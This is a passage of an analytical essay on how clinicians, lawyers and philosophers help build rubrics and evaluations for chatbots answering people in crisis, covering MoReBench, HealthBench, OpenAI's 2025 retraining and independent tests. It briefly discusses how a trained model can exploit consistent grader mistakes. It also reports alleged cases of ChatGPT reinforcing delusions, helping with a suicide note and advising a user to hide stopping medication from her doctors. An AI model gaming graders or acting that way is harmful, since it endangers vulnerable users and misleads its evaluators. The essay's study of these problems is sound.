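Both answers score 75, although one of them could send the parent to prison.

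The same thing can happen with the real rubrics. The weights in the expedition rubric add up to 51, ignoring their signs. An answer that made every positive point and then recommended leaving Alex behind would lose only 3 of those 51 points and score 94. Yet the experts' instructions reserve −3 for errors so severe that they make an answer actively harmful or invalidate its reasoning.

A rubric for grading replies to people in danger shouldn't let many small merits outweigh one serious mistake. A developer could give zero to any answer that meets a −3 criterion, much as Spring Health's test of chatbots gave the worst rating for a single serious fault. But grading errors would then do more damage. If a rubric had three such criteria and the grader wrongly marked each one as met in 5% of harmless answers, about 14% of those answers would get a zero.

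Rubrics also favour long answers, because every extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion. To correct for this, the researchers report a second version of the score, multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of a model's answers in characters. The correction is crude, since a model that averaged 40 points with 500 characters would tie with one that averaged 80 points with 1,000. But some correction seems necessary, especially in training, because training on the uncorrected score could produce replies that mention everything when a suicidal user may need only three sentences.

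### Letting a model do the grading

A rubric saves professionals' time only if someone or something else can apply it. MoReBench used a language model that read an answer and a single criterion and replied only "yes" or "no". As a first step in testing this, two human experts independently graded answers from three models to 100 scenarios. Their agreement (a kappa of 0.75) was far higher than that of the three psychiatrists who rated whole replies. But this only shows that the experts usually agreed on whether an answer met a criterion. They might still have disagreed about whether it was the right criterion or deserved its weight.

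The researchers then used F1 scores to compare automated judges with one expert's labels for 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria. The F1 score for "met" combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with how many of the truly met criteria it finds. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", calculated this average separately for each of the three models and for advisory and agent scenarios, and reported the lowest of the five results.

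| Automated judge | Lowest F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 77.5% | $156.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 76.3% | $1.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.3% | $0.86 |

GPT-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, was about 80 times cheaper than GPT-5 and almost as accurate, so the researchers used it for everything else.

The best judge was still noticeably less reliable than a second expert. If about half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that the experts agreed on about 88% of them, and a second expert's F1 would also be about 88%. The real gap is probably smaller than ten points because the judges' figures are their worst results. Scattered mistakes matter little over 23 criteria, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. For example, if a judge accepts any mention of "emergency orders" as an explanation of them, the model will learn to include the phrase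 without explaining it.

### Whether the rubrics reward good reasoning

The researchers also tested whether their rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 of the dilemmas, six experts each wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. The high-quality arguments for the two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average (p = 0.56), and the researchers concluded that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning.

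This test could miss biased rubrics. Because the researchers assigned the conclusions at random, each group of writers would have argued for the side the rubric favoured about half the time. All 30 rubrics could have been biased, some towards acting and others against it, and the two averages would still have been similar. The gap between the opposing arguments within each dilemma would be more informative.

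Scores for low-, medium- and high-quality arguments differed significantly, but this was an easy test because the instructions told experts to write low-quality arguments like those of an average middle-school pupil. Even the experts' best arguments earned only a little over half the available credit, or about three-quarters if the researchers used the formula as printed. Either 500 words are too few to cover a typical rubric, or the rubrics include many points that a good argument can leave out.

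The expedition rubric also has a gap that a doctor would probably have noticed. Confusion at high altitude can be a sign of brain swelling, which can be fatal, and the standard treatment is to descend at once. None of the 20 criteria mentions this. One criterion deducts credit if an answer calls either option "universally the correct option", so a doctor's direct advice to descend might score worse than a balanced discussion of grant funding. A moral philosopher is a layperson on the medical fact that matters most here, and would probably have written a better rubric with a doctor.

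The scenarios are partly artificial. Many come from two existing collections, DailyDilemmas and AIRiskDilemmas, and the researchers used language models to make some of them longer and the choices harder. They also used models to turn published ethics cases into questions with two options. Real users don't always describe their problems so neatly, and the best reply may point out a third option. Of the experts, 74% were men and 55% came from the United States, so they don't represent people in general.

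The paper's main results come from models' thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The models, all from 2025, satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The 81% is less reassuring than it seems, because even an empty response would satisfy every negative criterion. A user in trouble acts on the final answer, but scores for thinking traces and final answers were only moderately correlated, at 0.47 after correcting for length, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

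### Physicians' criteria as a training signal

The researchers built MoReBench to evaluate models and did not train one on it. Most of the evidence about training on professionals' criteria comes from medicine and uses HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. A language model grades answers against the physicians' rubrics, which contain about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

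HealthBench scores an answer by dividing the points it earns, minus any penalties, by the total of the positive weights. The two answers to the parent would also tie under this formula, at 67. According to the survey, good averages can hide dangerous weaknesses. The best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third below their averages, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking missing context.

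Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics in place of a reward model. For each prompt, the model in training wrote 16 answers. GPT-4o mini graded them against that prompt's rubric, and the training algorithm made the better-scoring answers more likely. The grader either checked the criteria one by one and added up the weights of those the answer met, or read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, but with it, it is harder to see why an answer scored well.

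In one experiment, they trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then tested each on 1,000 other prompts against the physicians' criteria. All the rubric versions in this comparison used the single mark.

| Training method | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from a grader with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks from a grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
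| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics raised the score by about 11 points compared with marks alone. Rubrics that a model derived from reference answers did just as well, even though the physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test criteria. The model-written rubrics scored 1.1 points higher, but that difference is too small to show that they were better.

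Professionals may not have to write every criterion themselves. A reference answer or a model-written rubric alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answers as a substitute for expert supervision, so a physician could write or approve one good answer and have a model turn it into a rubric.

Training the model to imitate expert answers worked worst, but the comparison isn't quite fair because GPT-4o mini graded the test and had also graded the other versions during training. Mistakes in a reference answer can also carry over into the rubric. In a related set of medical questions, one criterion requires an answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, because the reference answer did. If that dose were wrong, training would reward every answer that repeated it.

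Professionals might contribute more by naming the mistakes a model must avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about such mistakes, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that useful warnings are hard to generate automatically because writing them requires anticipating how the model is most likely to fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise. However, the experiment did not separately test warnings written by physicians.

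A short general list of criteria can't replace all this work. When the researchers used the same criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information, the model did worse than with rubrics for individual prompts. Having professionals write a rubric for each prompt is expensive, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of writing medical rubrics by hand "prohibitive". It also warns that criteria a model generates from its own knowledge can be well formed but poorly grounded in the facts of the task.

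Some later work has therefore automated the training rubrics and kept the physicians' criteria as a test. For *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics from two automatic methods, and graded its answers to 500 other prompts against the physicians' criteria. Their own method scored higher than the other at every checkpoint. They did not train a version on the physicians' rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether automatic rubrics are an adequate replacement. The same model also graded answers in both training and testing, which could reward answers that suit that grader.

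Criteria may also need to change as a model improves and makes different mistakes. The method in *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training, and it changed 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. These revisions could make a rubric more useful, but a physician might not agree with the new wording. If a company still presented the revised rubric as the physicians' judgment, it would make the mistake Coyne calls misattribution. Physicians could review the changes, although this would use some of the time that automation saved.

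More training on the same rubric doesn't always help. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts that each had about seven expert-curated criteria. The model's average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The automated grading cost only about $12. However, the criteria covered how well the model followed complex instructions, which is much easier to check than whether it handled a dilemma well.

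A single total score can also hide a rare but serious failure. The method in *APTER* (2026) records the score on each criterion, so developers can diagnose a particular weakness and train the model to correct it. If a chatbot gives good general advice but often fails to ask about immediate danger, fixing that failure seems more useful than raising its average score. The experiments with HealthBench and instruction following don't show how well rubrics would work for moral dilemmas, although OpenAI has used written guides, or taxonomies, for mental health conversations.

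### Lawyers who discussed cases

A rubric for one prompt can't grade answers to a different one. So either the model has to generalise from the prompts it trained on, or professionals have to identify which features of a situation should change the answer. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) tried to identify such features for legal advice.

The researchers held seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 participants: 12 attorneys, four law faculty members, three law students and a legal researcher. The workshops used 33 realistic questions collected from a Reddit forum for legal advice and from an attorney's practice, covering areas such as family law, housing and employment. Each participant chose two to four questions. For each one, they picked a suitable type of response, from outright refusal to a recommended course of action, and noted what had influenced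 their choice. The group then discussed the choices for about half an hour.

The discussions produced 25 factors that should affect a response, including the user's location, what is at stake, and whether the user can afford the help the answer recommends. A lay rater could easily miss some of these. For example, a client's conversation with a lawyer is usually privileged, but one with a chatbot usually isn't, and a court can order the company to hand it over. So the former partner's lawyer might obtain a chat in which the parent planned to leave secretly. A lay rater comparing two otherwise helpful answers would have little reason to notice that neither warned of this.

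The participants agreed less about what the AI should do. Nobody chose a content warning alone, few chose a recommended action, and most preferred responses that gave information or helped the user think through the question. Many distinguished between legal information and legal opinion. On this view, a chatbot may say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state, but not whether someone who fell asleep drunk in a parked car has broken the law. Several wanted the AI to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting, although one objected that narrowing the facts and applying rules to them starts to turn the AI into the user's lawyer.

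Factors other than legal knowledge probably also influenced these preferences. Participants who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personalised answers. Lawyers also have a financial interest in whether free software gives legal advice, and the rules against practising law without a licence protect their income as well as the public. Their concern about invented court cases applied to the models of 2023 and may be less relevant to newer ones, but the risk to confidentiality doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

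Discussion has one clear advantage over separate ratings. Cheong and colleagues report that participants noticed gaps in their own analyses as they built on each other's points. The list could also include a factor that only one lawyer thought of.

### Building a collection of cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by members of the same team, also proposes a way to turn such discussions into a collection of precedents. Researchers gather a small set of real questions, and professionals identify the factors that matter. A language model then writes variations of each question by changing those factors. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful different responses would be, and correct any variations that make no sense.

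One of their starting questions came from the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data and wants a legal strategy. The lawyers pointed out that the advertisers' data practices matter too. GPT-4 then wrote three versions of the question, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data without sharing it with the company, or collect data and share it.

This could cover many more cases. If all 25 factors applied to all 33 questions and the model wrote three variations for each, there would be 2,475 cases. But they would vary only in ways somebody had thought of. Many would also differ in just one detail, and even many variations on a tenancy dispute would not help a model with a custody order.

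Under the proposal, professionals say what matters and the public says what is acceptable. This division resembles Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, but it works only if the public knows enough to judge. Professionals could help by adding a short note on the law to each case, like the explanation about antibiotics in the Bangalore study.

### Deciding a new case by comparison

A model can use a collection of judged cases to answer a question that nobody has judged before. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a method that works roughly like a common-law court. A person or model retrieves similar past cases, selects the ones that apply, and bases the new judgment on them.

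In an invented example, the collection contains two settled cases. One is the parent who wants to flee a violent former partner. The approved response warns about the law, asks about immediate danger and explains emergency orders. The other is a divorced parent planning a two-week holiday abroad with the other parent's written consent. There, the approved response lists the documents to carry. A new user then asks what she needs for a two-week holiday abroad with her children, and adds that their father hasn't agreed and "gets angry when I ask".

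| Case | Length of stay | Other parent's consent | Fear of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled: flight from a violent partner | Indefinite | No | Yes |
| Settled: agreed holiday | Two weeks | Yes | No |
| New question | Two weeks | No | Possibly |

A search for similar wording would probably retrieve the case about the agreed holiday, and the model would reply with a list of documents. A lawyer would see that consent and safety matter more than the length of the trip, so the case about fleeing violence is the better precedent. The model shouldn't copy the response from that case in full, because the user hasn't said that she is in danger. It could warn her that travelling without consent may be illegal, and ask what happens when the father gets angry. If professionals approve the new response, the case joins the collection.

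*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author now works with researchers developing this method, describes it as appealing because it can help people agree on particular cases when they can't agree on broader principles. A psychiatrist who puts safety first and one who cares most about engagement might approve the same reply for different reasons. But they won't always agree, and the lawyers reached only limited consensus even after discussing specific cases.

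Precedents can also spread mistakes. If professionals approve a bad response to one case, the model may repeat it in every case that looks similar. Courts deal with this through appeals and published reasons, and a developer would likewise need a way for professionals to challenge and overturn earlier decisions. A model may also rely on the nearest precedent when nothing in the collection is similar, as would be true of the new kinds of events L.A. Paul describes. In such cases, it would be safer for the model to say it is unsure and for the developer to send the case to a professional.

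A collection of cases is quick to update. Feng and colleagues keep their cases separate from the model, so a developer can add one without retraining. In the first week of a pandemic, for example, epidemiologists could write a case about visiting an elderly parent, and the chatbot could start using it the same day.

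## What happened when clinicians helped to retrain ChatGPT

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating ChatGPT's answers. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the best public record of professionals helping to change a widely used chatbot, although it is OpenAI's account of its own product.

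### How common the conversations are

OpenAI estimated how many users and messages show signs of trouble in three areas: severe mental illness, suicide, and emotional reliance on AI.

| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | No estimate |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, explicit or implicit | No estimate | 0.05% |
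| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

At these rates, a random sample of 33,000 messages, the number of prompts that OpenAI's raters ranked for InstructGPT, would contain about 17 with signs of suicidal thoughts and about three with signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the shares of users had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 possible signs of psychosis or mania.

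These estimates are fragile because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when the real cases are rare. Suppose 100 of a million messages show signs of psychosis and an automatic detector finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other messages, the estimate is almost six times the true figure. If it wrongly flags only 0.01%, the estimate is still almost twice the true figure.

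Reviewers can correct for false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged messages. Missed cases are harder to count. In this example, 20 remain among nearly a million unflagged messages, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 to expect to find one. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. A lower figure next year might therefore not mean that fewer users were in danger.

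The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes hints and thoughts of suicide without a plan. A sign in a chat isn't a diagnosis, since a novelist or a worried friend might write some of the same sentences.

### What the clinicians did

OpenAI describes a five-step process. Its staff identify the kinds of harm that could occur, then begin to measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. They review their definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety. Next, they train the model and change the product to reduce unsafe outcomes. Finally, they measure the results and repeat the steps where needed.

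Throughout the process, OpenAI relies on written guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI uses the guides to teach the model and to score it, so each guide works like a rubric for a whole class of conversations.

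In one published example, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says plainly that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges the fear, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. In another, a user prefers talking to AI over people. The model says it can't replace people, but asks what makes chatting with it feel easier. One clinician might welcome that question as a way to understand the user's loneliness, while another might object that it prolongs the chat.

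The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners did at least one of four jobs:

- writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- analysing the model's responses
- rating the safety of responses from different models
- advising OpenAI on its general approach

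OpenAI doesn't say how many did each job, so somebody who gave general advice counts the same as somebody who rated hundreds of replies. It also doesn't say whether the ratings helped to train a reward model or only tested the finished system. The case shows that professionals can contribute to a model's training, but it doesn't clearly show that their ratings were used for human feedback training. In Coyne's terms, the clinicians seem to have supplied evidence, while the company kept the authority to decide what counted as good behaviour.

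### Three sets of results

OpenAI measured the new model in three ways.

| Area | Fewer undesired replies, according to clinicians (new GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o) | Fewer non-compliant replies in real use (October GPT-5 compared with August) | Automated test score (August, then October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 65% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 65% | 77%, then 91% |
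| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | About 80% | 50%, then 97% |

All the figures show an improvement, but they aren't directly comparable. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures reflect everything that changed between the two generations. OpenAI published no clinician comparison of the versions just before and after the October update, so the only measurements of the update itself are the company's estimates from real use and its automated tests.

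Clinicians also judged whether a reply was desirable, a different standard from that of the automated graders, which applied OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document about the same update, reports the score as the share of replies that contain nothing those policies disallow, so a cold or useless reply could still pass.

The test scores imply that failures fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and 94% for emotional reliance. Two of these reductions are much larger than OpenAI's estimates from real use. This may be partly because OpenAI chose test cases that existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better overall.

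The suicide results also differ between the main announcement and the addendum. In the announcement, scores rose from 77% to 91%, which means failures fell by 61%. The addendum lists two self-harm tests, on which scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%, so failures fell by 47% and 44%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The clinicians' figures have a different weakness because OpenAI gives the relative reduction in undesired replies without the underlying rates. If each model produced half of the 677 replies and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. If only 10% of GPT-4o's replies were undesired, the interval would run from a slight increase to a 64% reduction.

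Clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were undesirable, but about 0.09 to 0.28 if only a fifth were. Disagreement could also have hidden some of the improvement. If each clinician mislabeled 15% of replies at random, they would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesirable replies then fell from 40% to 15%, their labels would show a fall from 43% to about 26%, so a 62% reduction would look like a 41% reduction. This assumes that the disagreements were errors, which the interviews with the three psychiatrists make doubtful.

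### How much was due to the clinicians

OpenAI did not train a second model with lay feedback alone, so nobody can say how much the clinicians added. The company also changed its policies, training and product at about the same time. It made some of its written goals more explicit, such as not affirming delusions and noticing indirect signs of suicide risk. It sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, widened access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks. Some of these changes could have lowered the rate of bad replies in real use even without the clinicians' ratings.

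For a rough comparison, the addendum also reports tests of both versions of GPT-5 in nine categories with little connection to mental health, such as hate speech, personal data and illicit advice. Failures fell in eight of the nine, with a median reduction of about 26%, and fell by more than half in two categories of sexual content. Mental health clinicians presumably contributed little to these categories, so the update seems to have made the model safer in general. The 44% and 47% reductions on the self-harm tests are larger than the median but smaller than those for sexual content.

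The reductions for mental health and emotional reliance were much larger, at 90% and 95% according to the addendum. Work aimed at those areas probably mattered, although they were also the two areas for which OpenAI had built new tests. Such work includes writing a policy, finding examples and training on them. A lay team could have done some of this, but might have written a worse policy without clinicians to correct it.

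GPT-4o is also an easy model to improve on. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave it a score of 36.7 for endorsing users' delusions, where lower is better. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 18.5, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 1.2. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o therefore reversed a decline from GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-5.4 is far better than either.

### What OpenAI changed next

A reply can look harmless on its own but harmful given what the user said an hour earlier. In 2025, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addressed dangers that emerge over several chats. It introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. If a user mentions wanting to die on Monday and asks for help with letters to their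 family on Thursday, a summary could let ChatGPT connect the two.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include, and how long the model should consider it. This work differed from rating replies, and their knowledge seems well suited to it because how long a warning sign stays relevant is partly a clinical question. Privacy also matters in deciding how long a company should keep a note about someone's suicidal thoughts.

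OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The final results are hard to judge without the starting rates, because a rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could affect later chats.

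Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during online experiments, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains in conversations where the danger is only implicit.

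Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, according to OpenAI, newer models followed policy in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, a conversation with 50 such replies would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one violation if failures were independent. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so the risk in ordinary use should be much lower.

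More than 80 licensed mental health experts also helped OpenAI to develop a new public test, MentalHealthBench (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies. For each conversation, two experts independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. The criteria carry weights from −10 to 10, a wider range than in MoReBench.

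OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations. This resembles the proposal to reserve rare, dangerous cases for professionals, although here the users and professionals helped test models rather than train them. The researchers concluded that users' views complement clinical guidance but can't replace it. Diario TI cautions that OpenAI built the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, and published the results.

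### Independent tests

Outside researchers have also found that newer models respond more safely. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

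GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. The newest models did so in roughly 2 to 36%. This supports OpenAI's claim of progress, but its competitors' models had the same problem and also improved, and the work of OpenAI's clinicians can't explain the competitors' improvement.

Longer conversations give similar results. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chat's history affects replies to a deluded user. According to 404 Media, the user believed reality is a computer simulation, and the full conversations ran to 116 turns. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, and GPT-5.2 was substantially safer.

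In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), two research assistants graded 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-5 mostly reinforced the user's delusion in the first few turns and recommended help only later. An average score for the whole conversation would hide this pattern.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for detecting crises in mental health conversations (8.95 out of 10 compared with 8.03) but lower for the safety of its advice (9.28 compared with 9.79). In a scenario about panic attacks, the safety score fell from 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. A developer that measured only crisis detection would have missed the decline in safety.

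The remaining failures are often ones a lay rater could overlook. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed suicide, but some still helped with farewell notes or with stories that seemed to be about the user's own death. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that replies increasingly mix helpful and harmful content, such as a suggestion to seek support followed by the requested note. A rater who checks only for a crisis number would approve such a reply.

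Clinicians who wrote their own test found a similar weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous signs. According to GeekWire, trained clinicians rather than automated graders scored the replies.

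The safeguards around a model can still fail when the danger is explicit. A study covered in Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* found that ChatGPT Health, a separate product launched in January 2026, did not reliably show crisis alerts even when users described specific plans to harm themselves.

Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, examined ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported the results in *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Clinical reviewers found much of the crisis content sound, but in many conversations that called for a referral to professional help, ChatGPT did not refer the user. Parents received only a few alerts after dangerous chats that lasted up to an hour. OpenAI replied that much of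 the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. If the findings are right, good wording from clinicians was of limited use because the system often failed to deliver it.

### Lawsuits and the limits of the retraining

Legal disputes over ChatGPT continued after the update. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases into a single proceeding, and OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerged. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced suits against the company on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more.

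One of these suits concerns events after the retraining. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that from January 2026 ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026) reports that, according to his parents, he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and nobody alerted them. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, such failures continued after the retraining, though a single case can't show whether they became rarer.

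Other suits involve dangers that the October work did not target. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop her seizure medication over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctors. A psychiatrist who rates replies about suicide might not see such a conversation, and a neurologist might be the right person to judge it. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available in the app until 13 February 2026, so improving the default model did not protect everyone. In another suit, listed in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him.

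Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company relies on expert opinion where it can but that "experts also aren't sure what to do". Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that the journalist Laura Reiley, whose daughter died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, called this answer "either disingenuous or misinformed". She argues that researchers have clearly said they need access to users' conversations.

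Altman is right that clinicians disagree about many replies. But ChatGPT also helped to edit her daughter's suicide note, and it's hard to imagine many clinicians defending that. Access to conversations would let outside researchers check OpenAI's figures, although Altman raises a serious objection about the privacy of users who have died and never consented to sharing theirs.

### Clinicians and philosophers at other companies

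Other developers also say they use outside expertise, but they give less detail. In a statement to Axios, Anthropic said it had invested in "expert-informed training" and in classifiers that recognise signs of crisis. Google described its approach as research-backed. In these statements, neither company said how many experts it used, what they did or how much they agreed, so the statements aren't enough for a comparison with OpenAI's programme.

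AI companies are also hiring philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. It also reports Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing ChatGPT's rules. The claim is hard to assess without knowing what they did, because a few philosophers drafting rules for every conversation could have more influence than hundreds who each answer a short survey.

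Critics quoted by The Week suspect companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. They add that even philosophers who are free to work as they like answer to investors and shareholders. These philosophers can still give good advice, and working inside a company gives them access to decisions that outsiders only hear about later. But a philosopher who can be fired may hesitate to oppose releasing a profitable product. The company can also advertise the philosopher's involvement while ignoring the advice, which is the misattribution that Coyne warns about.

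Clinicians who evaluate a company's models can face similar pressure if they depend on that company for work or data. Transluce also needed the companies' cooperation, since OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people use their chatbots. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with its transcripts and grading criteria, so others could judge how independent the evaluation was.

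## What it costs to combine professional and lay feedback

Finding rare cases can cost far more than having people judge them. A developer who compares only what psychiatrists and crowdworkers charge will therefore get the budget wrong and may cut the wrong part of it.

### Prices for labels

Lay labels are cheap when the task is simple. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers to mark which features of its subject a text praises or criticises. The crowdworker studies took no more than two days each and cost roughly £828 in total. Students did similar work for course credit but needed several weeks. Experts spent several hours refining existing labels, and the researchers thought having experts label a large dataset from scratch would be expensive and hard to organise because so few are available.

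*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives prices for labelling hate speech on TikTok.

| Who or what did the labelling | Task | Approximate price per item |
|---|---|---|
| Three crowdworkers | Praise and criticism | £0.41 |
| One human label | Hate speech | $0.08 |
| A model on the researchers' own computers | Praise and criticism | At most $0.0025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, through OpenAI's paid service | Praise and criticism | $0.36 |
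| A cheaper commercial model | Hate speech | $0.001 |

Dilemmas cost more to label than simple items because they take longer to read. *CrowdAgent* (2025) lists several published price schemes for human labels, including a flat 1.5 cents for a simple item and 11 cents for every 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Under the second scheme, labeling a 1,000-token conversation would cost $2.20.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on labelling projects, half of them in law. Seven regarded expert labels as the gold standard but said that limits such as money and time kept them from using experts regularly. A large AI company has more money than a university team, so the number of suitable professionals may limit it more than their fees do.

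### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants 500 real examples of a dilemma that occurs in one message in 10,000. An automatic filter catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. To catch 500, it must scan about 5.6 million messages, and it flags about 56,000 of them. A professional charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes to read and judge a conversation, so each reading costs $25. Two more professionals then read each true case, because a single opinion is unreliable.

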